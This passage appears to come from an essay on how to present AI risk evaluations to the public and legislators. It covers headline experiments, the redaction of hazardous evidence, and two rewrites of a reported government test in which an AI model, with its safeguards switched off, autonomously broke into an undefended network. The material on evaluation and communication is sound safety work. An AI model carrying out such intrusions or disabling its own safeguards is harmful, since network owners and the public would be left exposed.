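- Travellers can watch for an abandoned bag, but most people can do nothing about a model's knowledge of viruses. The people who can act are developers, laboratories, DNA suppliers and legislators.
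- A government department issued the terrorism alerts. AI companies often rate their own products, and may gain from making them sound either safe or powerful.

### Does one danger crowd out others?

In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The experiments tested some critics' claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation.

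This is consistent with the doctors halving their estimate for gastroenteritis once they saw more diagnoses, because they knew that their probabilities had to add up to 100%. Worries have no fixed total, so someone can become more concerned about biological weapons and stay just as concerned about fraud. Crowding out is more likely where the total is fixed, as with a regulator's budget or an hour of a committee's time.

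The experiment is good evidence against the distraction argument, at least for opinions measured soon after people read a headline. It didn't compare a named hazard with a capability trend. A study could do so by showing one group a finding about hacking, another a finding about the pace of progress and a third neither, then asking all three about the same list of harms.

### Evidence that would help an attacker

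Evaluators can't publish everything they know about a hazard. For example, a list of the mistakes people made while writing a virus protocol would help the next person avoid them. But the public needs some reason to believe the evaluators' conclusions.

Much of the evidence is safe to share if the evaluator reports how well people did and leaves out how they did it. Anthropic did this with its protocol trial: it published the number of critical failures people made but not what they were. A writer can also name general obstacles that attackers already know about, such as the need for laboratory skill. Support theory predicts that naming obstacles will make the danger seem less likely, so a writer should include them only if tests show that they still hold.

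Readers should also learn why something is missing. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. Its April report on Mythos Preview has a single notice saying that the company removed text either because it could help people misuse AI or because it was commercially sensitive. Those reasons deserve different amounts of trust, but readers can't tell from the notice which one applies to a given gap.

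When a company redacts part of a report, the best substitute for publishing the missing text is to have an outside reviewer read it. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers also say publicly whether anything removed from the report is relevant to their disagreements with the company. But the policy requires such a review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A heavily redacted finding about biological weapons isn't enough by itself to require a review, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one.

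If no outsider has seen the evidence, the message should say so: "The company has not published the details because they could help someone make a weapon, and no independent expert has checked them."

### One hacking result, written twice

The AI Security Institute's December finding about GPT-6.2 Astra could appear in a newspaper like this:

OpenAI's AI model GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected computer network without human help in all twelve of its attempts, in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost under $200. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start, so the test does not show that a criminal could do this with the version the public uses. The result is still a good reason to install security updates as soon as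 they arrive. The test did not cover dangers other than hacking.

A legislator needs to know what to ask for:

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-protected company network without human help, at least when nobody is defending it. It succeeded in all twelve attempts in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, at a typical cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. The institute switched off the model's safeguards to measure its full ability, and a setup error gave it some help. OpenAI rates this ability "Critical", its highest level. The rating describes what the model can do, not how likely an attack is. The test did not show whether the safeguards on the public version would stop a determined attacker, or whether an alert security team would stop the model. A legislature could require independent tests of both. It could also ask whether hospitals, water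 companies and public offices have anyone watching their networks at night.

Both versions put the test conditions close to the result, so that an editor can't easily cut one without the other. Neither describes a blackout or a hospital in chaos. The newspaper version leaves out "Critical" because explaining the word would take a sentence and give the reader nothing to act on. The legislator's version explains it because the legislator will see the word elsewhere.

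### A comprehension test before publication

An evaluator could test the newspaper message in a day or two with about 300 people, split randomly into three groups of 100. The first group reads the message. The second reads only the label: "OpenAI's newest model has reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber capability." The third reads nothing. The first two groups then answer these questions without looking back at what they read.

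| Question | Right answer | Mistake it detects |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the twelve attempts succeeded? | All of them | Missing the main result |
| Was anyone defending the network? | No | Missing a condition of the test |
| Does the test show that a criminal could do this with the public version? | No | Confusing ability with risk |
| Does it show that the model can help make biological weapons? | No | Extending the finding to other hazards |

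People who saw only the label can't know the answers to the first two questions, so "I can't tell" counts as correct for them. The last two questions allow a fair comparison between the groups.

All three groups also rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a major AI-assisted cyberattack is in the next year, and say how worried they are about hacking, biological weapons, fraud and job losses. Answers from the group that read nothing show what people already believed. If people who read the message are much less worried about fraud than that group, the message may be drawing their attention away from fraud.

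The evaluator should look at the spread of answers as well as the average. In the flea experiment, giving each flea's probability lowered the average rating by about 8 points. The average would have fallen by the same amount if 17% of readers had answered 10 instead of 58 and nobody else had changed their answer. The average alone doesn't show whether everyone shifted slightly or a few readers misunderstood completely, and these problems have different remedies.

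Readers should then explain their estimate in a sentence or two, as Ingendahl and colleagues had people do. These explanations help identify the phrase that misled someone, but they are less reliable for scoring. In that study, two coders between them judged that 47 of 192 people had misunderstood, but they agreed on only 24 of those 47.

The evaluator should set the pass mark in advance, for example that 80% of readers must answer each question correctly. With 100 readers, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points, which is small enough to detect a sentence that misleads a third of them. If the message fails on a question, the evaluator rewrites the sentence responsible and tests the revised message on 100 new people.
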